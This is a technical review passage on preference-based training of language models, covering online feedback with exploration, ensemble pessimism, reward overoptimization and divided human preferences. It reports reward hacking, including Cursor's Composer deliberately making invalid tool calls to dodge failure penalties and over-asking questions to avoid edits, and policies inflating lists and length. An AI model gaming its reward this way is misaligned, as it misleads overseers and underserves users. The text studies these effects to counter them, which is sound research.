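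The responses in Asghari and colleagues' system are not a fair sample. When the policy writes them, it chooses each word or piece of a word from only its five most probable options, and the system then trains on selected pairs. Suppose the policy gives two sensible responses, A and B, a probability of 45% each and a garbled response, C, the remaining 10%. This kind of sampling never produces C. Training on A and B with signals of +0.2 and −0.2 raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount, and does nothing to C's. The nudge adds

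$$\epsilon\times(0.1,\ 0.1,\ -0.2)$$

to the three logits, so C becomes less likely even though nobody has judged it.

In a real network, unlike in this example, all responses depend on the same weights. Lowering the probability of a rejected response can therefore raise the probability of others that no rater has seen, and over many updates the policy may drift toward text that the reward model cannot score reliably. The nudge plausibly helps by counteracting this drift, but Asghari and colleagues' experiments do not test that explanation.

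A small constant may also not be enough, because *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* finds that a constant ensures stability in general only if it is large enough to remove every negative signal. Here that would require $\epsilon=0.5$, and the policy would no longer learn directly to avoid rejected responses.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, prove that adding the constant is also a form of pessimism when a policy is trained on a fixed dataset with a KL penalty. Under certain conditions, the policy maximises its reward according to the least favourable reward model that still fits the data. In their analysis, the constant should shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of examples $n$ grows, so it should be a tenth as large with 100 times as much data. The proof does not cover a reward model and policy that keep changing together.

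### How the system chooses its questions

Asghari and colleagues tested online training both with random questions and with questions chosen by uncertainty. For the second version, they used an epistemic neural network as the reward model. Its ensemble has 100 trained networks on a shared backbone, each paired with a smaller fixed network that serves as its prior function.

A separate main head, which has no fixed partner, gives a single best estimate. Every choice updates the main head and all 100 trained networks, but only the main head's updates change the backbone. The extra networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

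Sixteen responses to a prompt make 120 pairs, and the system requests feedback on the pair for which the ensemble members' predicted preferences have the highest variance. One prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral", and the lowest-variance pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment". A choice between the two responses in the lowest-variance pair would give the reward model very little information about what makes an answer correct.

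In the Gemini Nano experiment, this rule eventually fell far behind double Thompson sampling because it kept selecting poor responses for feedback. The problem may be smaller here, because the policy gradually stops producing responses that feedback has shown to be poor.

### A tenfold gain and a thousandfold projection

The rater was simulated by a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. After each batch, the researchers could compare the new policy with the starting model on 1,000 prompts kept out of training. The win rate is the average probability that the simulated rater prefers the new policy's response. With exploration, the online system needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000.

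The paper's other headline figure, a 1,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the formula

$$w(n)=1-0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of each method after $n$ choices, with separate values of $a$ and $b$. According to the fitted curves, their system with a million choices would match offline training with a billion.

Small errors in the fit would change this figure a lot. If $b_1$ is the exponent for the online system and $b_0$ the exponent for offline training, the gain after $n$ choices is proportional to $n^{b_1/b_0-1}$. For the gain to rise from 10-fold at 20,000 choices to 1,000-fold at a million, $b_1$ has to be about 2.2 times $b_0$. If it were 1.8 times $b_0$, the gain at a million would be about 230-fold.

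The projection also assumes that offline training would keep following its curve until the number of choices reached 5,000 times the number of prompts in the experiment. Under the formula, both methods approach a win rate of 100%, but either could level off at a lower rate. Asghari and colleagues cite a study in which much more preference data brought little improvement. If offline training levelled off, no number of choices would let it catch up, and if the online system levelled off first, the gain would be smaller than projected. The thousandfold gain is therefore closer to a hypothesis about how the two methods scale than to a measurement like the tenfold gain.

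### How much comes from exploration?

The paper attributes large gains to both online updating and exploration but does not quantify them separately. According to The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, the curves show that periodic training and plain online training both help but perform worse than the version with exploration.

Comparing the version with exploration to plain online training isolates the effect of exploration fairly well. Both select a pair of responses from the same kind of pool of 16, and the main difference is that plain online training selects the pair at random. The version with exploration also has a more complex main head, but Asghari and colleagues found that such a head did not improve the other methods. Selecting better pairs for feedback therefore seems necessary for the full tenfold gain.

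The benefit of online updating is harder to isolate. Compared with offline training, the online system uses fresher responses, applies the nudge, trains on the best and worst of 16 responses, and does extra training on prompts without feedback. Any of these could contribute to its lead.

The periodic results are also inconclusive. A round of 400 batches contains 25,600 choices, so at 20,000 choices the periodic system is still collecting responses from the starting model, as offline training does. Shorter rounds might have captured more of the gain, but they would have required more computation.

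### Limits of the evidence

The same simulated rater provided the feedback and judged the final policies, and its choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which people's choices do not. A policy could therefore raise its win rate by learning preferences peculiar to the simulation. In an extreme case of this, Oh and colleagues trained models with online DPO and used a weak reward model as the judge. Win rates often exceeded 90% while average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro is a much stronger basis for a judge, but win rate alone cannot rule out a similar loss.

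The experiment covered one 9-billion-parameter model and only single responses. Asghari and colleagues leave conversations and agents to future work. They say they do not intend "to provide sufficient detail to reproduce our results", and they omit the values of $\epsilon$, $\beta$ and $\eta$. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published replication.

With human raters, the system would have to wait for the slowest of 64 answers before each update. Twenty thousand choices make about 313 batches, so if each choice took five minutes, as Gleave and Irving estimated for summaries, 64 people working in parallel would need about 26 hours. That seems practical, although real raters would not all be available at once. The system also generates 32 responses per choice, compared with about four for offline training, but it needs only a tenth as many choices, so it generates a similar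 amount of text overall.

### A competing method

AERO (Singhal et al., November 2026) aims to reduce the number of labels needed by identifying which prompts need a rater. The current policy generates 20 responses to each prompt, and each member of an ensemble of reward models votes for the best one. The entropy of the votes measures how much the members disagree. In each batch, an automatic threshold separates high-entropy prompts from low-entropy ones.

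Prompts with high entropy go to the rater. For the others, the ensemble labels the pair of responses for which its average prediction is most confident. These artificial labels train only the policy, because a reward model trained on its own labels could reinforce its mistakes. AERO also discards pairs for which the ensemble members predict preference probabilities close to 50%, though removing this filter made little difference.

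The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges responses against those of a reference model. The win rates are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, and the number of labels is in brackets. SEA is the Thompson sampling method from *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, and COPO adds a bonus for rarely tried responses.

| Method | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3, 8B |
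|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.1% | 8.1% | 29.7% |
| Online DPO | 12.9% (64,000) | 8.8% (64,000) | 40.5% (38,400) |
| COPO | 12.5% (64,000) | 11.1% (64,000) | 38.9% (38,400) |
| SEA | 14.2% (45,300) | 11.5% (45,300) | 44.4% (27,300) |
| AERO | 15.3% (31,500) | 11.7% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA and less than half as many as online DPO. Its win rate was clearly higher than SEA's only on the Qwen model, and the results for the largest model come from a single run. Singhal and colleagues also tried choosing the same proportion of prompts for the rater at random. This worked less well in all three of their paired runs, so the ensemble's disagreement helped identify where labels were useful.

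These savings are much smaller than tenfold, but the comparison is also harder because every method in the table already collects feedback on its current responses. Singhal and colleagues cite Asghari's paper but did not test its algorithm. Their rater was also a reward model that always gave the same answer to the same question.

If all of AERO's ensemble members make the same error, as reward models built on the same pretrained model can, their votes agree, so AERO trains the policy on the wrong label without asking the rater. Asking the rater about every prompt would reduce this problem.

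### A product that learns from its users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, already updates a commercial model from live feedback, using a system that Daily Dose of DS described in March 2026. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor can release a new version of Composer, its coding model, as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns people's reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and tests the new version before releasing it. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data comes from the version being trained.

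Cursor compared versions by giving them to different groups of users. Edits by the improved version were 2.28% more likely to remain in people's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest, and the comparison does not show whether the same feedback would have been less useful offline. Jackson and colleagues do not describe any uncertainty estimates. The rewards also measure what users accept, which may differ from what serves them best.

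Live training led to reward hacking at least twice. In one case, Cursor discarded training examples in which its model, Composer, made an invalid call to a tool, such as one for reading files. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a task has a 30% chance of success. Trying the task earns −0.4 on average, while a deliberately invalid call earns 0 because the example is discarded. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor began counting those calls as failures.

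The other case was harder to spot. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Asking is often right, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to detect with real users, because a model that games its reward still has to satisfy people who want their work done. This helps only if users notice the problem and their reactions affect the reward or reach the engineers. Jackson and colleagues also expect feedback to become less frequent as agents work for hours without supervision, although each judgement would then cover a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

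## Does distrusting uncertain rewards prevent reward hacking?

Cursor's engineers corrected the reward only after Composer had learned to exploit it. Pessimism is meant to prevent such exploitation, but it can work only if the reward model's uncertainty is high where its errors are large.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

The standard picture of reward hacking comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these, and then optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

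They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Their measure of how far optimisation had gone was $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-$n$ sampling, this divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

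$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and the method. With $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, for example, the best-of-$n$ score peaks at 1.25 when $d=2.5$, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. At $d=5$ the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from results with up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

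Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. Its effect was similar to stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. DPO and similar methods do not use a separate reward model, but they also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too.

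Ordinary noise in the proxy cannot explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the true rewards and the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. On average, the true reward then rises by half as much as the proxy score, so more optimisation never lowers it. If the gold score falls, the errors at extreme scores must be larger than this model predicts. A penalty can help only if it is larger for the responses that the proxy overrates, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

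Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of data affects the curve, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons $N$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score increased linearly with $\sqrt{\log N}$. For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a linear fit in $\sqrt N$. A linear fit in $\log N$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

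The rule comes from comparing two bounds. $N$ comparisons involve at most $2N$ responses, and if rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, choosing among those responses can raise the reward by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2N)}$ on average. A policy at a KL divergence of $K$ from the starting policy can raise it by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. It therefore makes sense to let $K$ grow roughly as $\log N$, and optimising further risks exploiting the proxy's errors. A 500-fold increase in data raises $\sqrt{\log N}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6. However, these comparisons all used responses from the starting policy, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptively collected comparisons to future work.

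### Three ways to combine an ensemble

A policy needs a single reward for each response, so an ensemble's scores $r_1,\dots,r_M$ have to become one number. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules:

$$\bar r=\frac1M\sum_m r_m,\qquad \min_m r_m,\qquad \bar r-\lambda\,\frac1M\sum_m(r_m-\bar r)^2 .$$

The mean includes no pessimism, so one member that greatly overrates a response can still raise its reward. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. The third rule subtracts the variance, scaled by $\lambda$, though some researchers subtract the standard deviation instead. The minimum and the variance penalty are meaningful only if the members share a zero point, so the centring described earlier matters.

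Suppose eight of ten members score one response 2 and the other two score it −2, while all ten score a second response 0.5. Ranking by the mean puts the disputed response first, with a score of 1.2. Ranking by the minimum puts it second, with a score of −2. The variance rule with $\lambda=0.5$ also puts it second, because its variance of 2.56 lowers its score to −0.08.

### A worst case with a price

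Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one principle. Let $p$ be the distribution of plausible rewards for a response, for instance with equal weight on each member's score. Imagine an adversary who may replace $p$ with any distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward low, but who pays a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $p$. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

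$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,p)\Big\}.$$

To solve this, define $Z=\mathbb E_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, which shifts weight towards low rewards. Rearranging the definition of $Q^*$ gives $r=-\beta\log\frac{Q^*(r)}{p(r)}-\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the expression in braces turns it into

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,Q^*)-\beta\log Z .$$

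The first term is never negative and is zero when $Q=Q^*$, so the minimum is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This is called the entropic reward. For the disputed response at $\beta=1$, it is

$$-\log\big(0.8\,e^{-2}+0.2\,e^{2}\big)\approx-0.46,$$

so the response that all ten members score 0.5 ranks first. The adversary has raised the combined weight of the two critical members from 20% to 93%. That lowers the expected reward to −1.73, and the KL cost adds back 1.27.

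The three rules follow from changing $\beta$ or simplifying the formula. When $\beta$ is very large, any change to $p$ costs too much, and the result is the mean. When $\beta$ approaches zero, changes cost almost nothing, all the weight goes to the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. In between, the formula expands to

$$\tilde r=\bar r-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2\beta}+\dots,$$

and the later terms vanish if $p$ is Gaussian. The variance rule is therefore the entropic reward for a Gaussian, with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. The table applies both formulas to the disputed response.

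| $\beta$ | Entropic reward | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At $\beta=0.25$, the variance rule gives −3.9, although no member scored the response below −2. The entropic reward cannot fall below the lowest score. At $\beta=1$, the variance rule penalizes the response less than the entropic reward does, because variance does not reflect that the disagreement comes from a few very low scores.

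Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because it is hard to estimate the shape of a distribution from a handful of scores. Even the variance has a typical error of about 71% when estimated from five members. They also set $\beta$ equal to the strength of the policy's KL penalty, which leaves one less setting to tune, but acknowledge that the two need not match. The paper clarifies what each rule assumes, but it has no experiments to show which works best.

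### Simulated judges and human preferences

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a setup like Gao's. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label comparisons for 46,000 prompts, then trained ensembles of five proxies on those comparisons. In most tests, each proxy had 44 million parameters. The members of an ensemble shared their pretraining and differed only in the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the data. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

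With best-of-$n$ sampling, all three rules improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single proxy when the labels were correct. With flipped labels, the improvement was 70% to 75%. The minimum and variance rules showed no reward hacking with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, but the gold score under the mean rule eventually fell when labels were flipped.

Reward hacking was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and variance rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably hurting performance. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which also limited the gold score. Pessimism with a small KL penalty therefore worked better than a strong KL penalty alone.

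These results do not support tying $\lambda$ to the KL penalty. With a KL penalty of 0.01, Hahami's formula gives a $\lambda$ of 50, whereas Coste and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best for best-of-$n$ sampling. The right value depends on the scale of the rewards and on how well the ensemble's spread matches its errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs chose better summaries than ensembles whose members shared one. The rule for combining the members' scores mattered less. Taking the mean was usually best or nearly best, subtracting the standard deviation helped slightly with some smaller models, and taking the minimum was worse overall. In reinforcement learning, the policy's scores from a larger reward model fell most often when it had trained against a single reward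 model, and least often when it had trained against an ensemble with different pretraining runs. A language model that had not been trained on the preference data detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did.

Even ensembles whose members had different pretraining failed to prevent several kinds of reward hacking. About 8% of the responses in the assistant's preference data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, about 50% of the assistant's responses did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong. All the ensemble members rewarded these changes, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem.

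Part of the difference between the two studies may come from how they define a good response. In a simulation, a response is good by definition if the gold model scores it highly. A policy that learns to write long answers has therefore succeeded if the gold model rewards length. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for changes that a reader would recognise as faults, so their results are better evidence about what would happen with people, although they also used automatic judges for the scores.

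### Errors that all members share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why disagreement misses such faults. Suppose member $m$'s error is $c+u_m$, where $c$ is common to all members and the $u_m$ are independent. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{M},\qquad \mathbb E[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

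Averaging reduces only the second part of the error, and disagreement measures only that part. Disagreement can therefore be a misleading measure of the total error, as two ensembles of five show.

| | Variance of shared error | Variance of individual errors | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ensemble | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.20 |
| Second ensemble | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

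The second ensemble's members disagree four times as much, but their average is far more accurate. A pessimistic rule, which penalises disagreement, would therefore penalise the more accurate ensemble more heavily.

No method that uses only the ensemble's scores can correct an error that every member shares. If every member overrates a response by 1, the scores are the same as if the response were better by 1 and no member overrated it. Telling the two cases apart takes outside evidence, such as a person's judgement or a program that checks the answer. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that when an ensemble has a shared bias, adding members makes the trained policy converge to the one that is best under the biased average.

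Afrin and Shihab also tested six ways of combining up to five real reward models, which chose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Using the mean score led to a correct answer 10.0% of the time. Using the minimum score and using a rule that penalised uncertainty each led to one 10.8% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. Five models together did better than one on average, but pessimism added no measurable benefit. The test was small, and only 41% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32.

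### Cheaper estimates and a milder penalty

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three heads on one backbone led to gold scores similar to those from three full models. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use only one reward model. They calculate uncertainty from its final embedding $z$, much as the Bayesian linear head does:

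$$u=b\sqrt{z^\top A^{-1}z},\qquad A=\lambda I+\sum_i\big(z_i^+z_i^{+\top}+z_i^-z_i^{-\top}\big).$$

Here $b$ sets the width of the confidence region and $\lambda$ keeps $A$ invertible. The sum uses each response's own embedding, whereas the Bayesian head uses the difference between the two embeddings. A feature that both responses shared in every comparison therefore counts as familiar, even though the comparisons gave no evidence about its value.

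In a simulation with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy, this uncertainty rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened. It tracked the gap about as well as an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models, and better than an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that penalising each response separately is too pessimistic. Suppose the only unknown is how much people value formality, $w$, which could be anything from −1 to 1. A formal response is worth $w$ and an informal one $-w$, so the worst case for each is −1. If each response is penalised separately, a policy that is formal half the time therefore averages −1. But no single value of $w$ makes both responses bad, and the policy's true average is 0 whatever $w$ is.

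AdvPO searches for the single plausible set of reward weights that is worst for the policy as a whole. It also subtracts the reward of reference responses, such as good answers written by people, so uncertainty about features that the policy's responses share with the reference responses cancels out.

They compared policies trained on real human preferences, combining GPT-4's judgements with human ones. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the first method in each row won and lost. The rest were ties.

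| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate penalties against ordinary training | 33.5 to 27.0 | 50 to 30 |
| AdvPO against ordinary training | 31.0 to 20.0 | 75 to 18 |
| AdvPO against separate penalties | 36.0 to 24.5 | 67 to 30 |
| AdvPO against an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models | 29.3 to 21.9 | 60 to 33 |
| AdvPO against ordinary training with reference responses | 35.5 to 25.0 | 55 to 39 |

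Much of AdvPO's large gain on summaries comes from the reference responses. When ordinary training also used them, AdvPO's lead shrank from 57 percentage points to 16. The full version of AdvPO beat the version without references by 74% to 17%. The remaining 16-point lead suggests that a milder form of pessimism helps, but less than the original comparison implies.

### Conformal intervals in policy training

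*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* changes how strongly the policy learns from an uncertain reward instead of lowering the reward itself. It modifies GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. One extreme reward can distort the whole group. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, while a long answer full of buzzwords scores 20 and pulls the mean of four responses up to 9. The long answer gets an advantage of +1.66, and the good one gets −0.15, so training discourages it.

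The proposed remedy gives each reward a conformal interval and converts its width into a noise variance $v_i$. Subtracting the average noise variance from $\sigma^2$ leaves an estimate $s^2$ of the real variation in quality. The new advantage is

$$\tilde A_i=\frac{s^2}{s^2+v_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{s}.$$

If the long answer has a noise variance of 100 and the others have 1, its advantage falls to +0.40. The good answer's advantage becomes −0.22, slightly lower than before, because the formula still uses the distorted mean. The weighting also shrinks the negative advantages of uncertain responses with low scores, so it is closer to ignoring uncertain rewards than to assuming the true rewards are low.

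The published experiments test only the intervals. On the half of each of the three datasets where the reward model was most certain, the method predicted ratings better than its competitors. On UltraFeedback, for example, it explained 79.4% of the variation, against 77.0% for the next best method. The abstract also mentions less reward hacking, but the experiments include no policy training, and the paper lists wider tests of reward hacking as future work. The intervals' guarantee would weaken as the policy moved away from the calibration data, which is when reward hacking becomes likely.

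### What pessimism costs

A response's reward can be uncertain because the response is a trick or because it is a new kind of good answer, and a pessimistic reward penalizes both. Hahami and colleagues show that reversing the signs in the entropic reward gives an optimistic one, $\beta\log\mathbb E_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. At $\beta=1$, the disputed response has an optimistic reward of 1.78 and a pessimistic reward of −0.46. If the reference policy gives the disputed and agreed responses equal probability, and the KL penalty also has $\beta=1$, the best policy produces the disputed response 28% of the time under the pessimistic reward, 67% under the mean and 78% under the optimistic one.

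If the eight favourable members are right, the disputed response is worth four times as much as the alternative. A pessimistic policy produces it less often, so people have fewer chances to judge it and the disagreement may last. An optimistic policy lets people see such responses sooner. Like RUNE's exploration bonus, though, optimism is suitable only while people are giving feedback and mistakes do little harm.

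Caution in offline training might even increase reward hacking in later online training. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model offline with increasingly strong KL constraints, then trained each one online against an ensemble of reward models. Their measure of accumulated reward hacking rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 as the constraint became stronger. They suggest that the constrained models produced less varied responses, which left fewer ways to improve without reward hacking. However, the models' entropy was nearly the same before online training, and the constraint setting also changed the penalty used online. Three runs with these complications are weak evidence, and they test the effect of staying close to a reference policy, not of distrusting uncertain rewards.

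An agent can train its main policy on pessimistic rewards while a separate, more exploratory policy supplies responses for people to judge. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) do something similar with an AI judge. Before the real training begins, they find out what a policy optimised against the judge would produce, ask experts to label a sample of that output, with extra weight on its rarer responses, and use the labels to correct the judge. In tests on clinical notes and on flattery of users, this reduced reward hacking, but the same procedure with labels on the original model's responses did not. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the experts, which Dandapanthula and colleagues concede is usually impossible to verify.

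## What do the estimates miss about people's errors, disagreements and values?

A reward model's epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about what raters will say. With enough answers, it can fall almost to zero even if the raters are mistaken or firmly divided. If their views change, it can stay low long after the old answers have stopped reflecting what they think.

### Two groups behind one reward

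Suppose 60% of people firmly prefer response A to response B, and 40% just as firmly prefer B. With unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry reward model learns a reward gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. Every member of an ensemble learns the same gap, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. The entropy decomposition classifies all the uncertainty as aleatoric, although no rater is unsure. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability and the KL penalty has $\beta=0.1$, the best policy picks A 98% of the time. Pessimism doesn't change this, because the ensemble members agree.

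*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous, one-off comparisons cannot reveal the split. In its model, each rater prefers A, prefers B or has no preference, and a rater with no preference flips a fair coin when forced to choose. The three populations in the table all choose A 60% of the time.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person asked twice gives different answers |
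|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B | 48% | 0% |
| Everyone has a 60% chance of choosing A each time | 48% | 48% |
| 20% always choose A and 80% have no preference | 48% | 40% |

Asking several people about the same pair helps to separate ignorance from noise, but it gives the same result for all three populations, which can be distinguished by asking the same person twice. Raters also need a "no preference" button, because without one, people who lean slightly towards A and people who usually have no view can give identical answers even when asked twice.

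Each of these cases calls for a different response. A system could personalise its answers for two firm groups, average out the noise of inconsistent raters, and ask more questions or abstain where people have no preference. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a rule that used only anonymous comparisons chose among these responses about as well as chance, but adding repeated questions and abstentions let it choose reliably. The simulations matched the theory's assumptions, including that a person's second answer does not depend on the first, whereas real raters may remember their first answer.

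### How a single reward settles a disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the criterion they applied, or the day of the week. They prove that, if response pairs are drawn uniformly at random, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about DPO.

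Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose there is a third response, C. The 60% rank the responses A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 70%, because everyone prefers it to C. The fitted reward of B is about 0.3 higher than that of A, although most people prefer A to B. If people had compared only A and B, A's reward would have been 0.41 higher than B's. An agent's choice of questions can therefore decide which group's favorite gets the highest reward, even when there is no epistemic uncertainty left. Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie, since A's supporters could give A the highest reward by claiming to prefer C to B.

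Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant that could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather read something else. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each lose 1 unit of benefit when the assistant mentions the grant, while the other 20% each gain 10 units. Mentioning the grant then has an average benefit of 1.2 units, but 80% of comparisons go against it. If the low-income students gained only 2 units each, the average would be −0.4 but the comparisons would be the same, so collecting more of them could not distinguish the two cases.

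### Predicting a range of rewards

Distributional preference learning trains a reward model to output a range of possible rewards for each response. One version outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and minimises

$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

when a person prefers $a$ to $b$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns a probability to each value on a fixed scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that the spread represents hidden context and not a shortage of data, so it need not disappear as the dataset grows.

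They tested the method on Anthropic's preference data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The combined models were trained without information about which criterion each rater had used. Among prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the jailbreak rate in the table is the share for which the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model | Criteria in the training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
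|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Fixed scale, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scale, ranked by the bottom 1% point | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking by the low end of the range is a form of pessimism about conflicting criteria. It roughly halved the ordinary model's jailbreak rate and lowered accuracy by 2 points. But it is not a general way to settle disagreements. In the Pell Grant example, a pessimistic assistant would still leave the information out, because the worst case for mentioning it is −1.

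The size of the spread is also ambiguous. A gap of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 4 gives the same predicted preference, 60%, as a gap of 0.1 with a combined standard deviation of 0.4. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han et al., 2026) fixes the scale by adding two labels to each response, for whether it passes a lower and a higher standard of quality. Suppose the standards are at 0 and 2. If a response passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 16% of the time, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the rates are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The method improved results on four datasets with divided opinions, but the labels came from other reward models and language-model judges, so the estimated spread partly depends on how those models score responses.

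A normal distribution has only one peak, so it cannot represent two opposed groups. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates rewards by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, which can produce a distribution of any shape. Where several people had rated the same response, the model's output had more distinct peaks as their disagreement grew.

Two peaks do not prove that there are two groups of raters. When Wang and colleagues train on comparisons alone, they have no ratings to use as targets, so they assign 0.5 to the preferred response and −0.5 to the other. A response that wins 60% of the time gets the same mixture of targets whether the raters are firmly divided or individually inconsistent.

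### One shared reward and unequal raters

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, keep a single reward but let some raters follow it more closely than others. The probability that a rater with characteristics $x$ prefers $a$ to $b$ is

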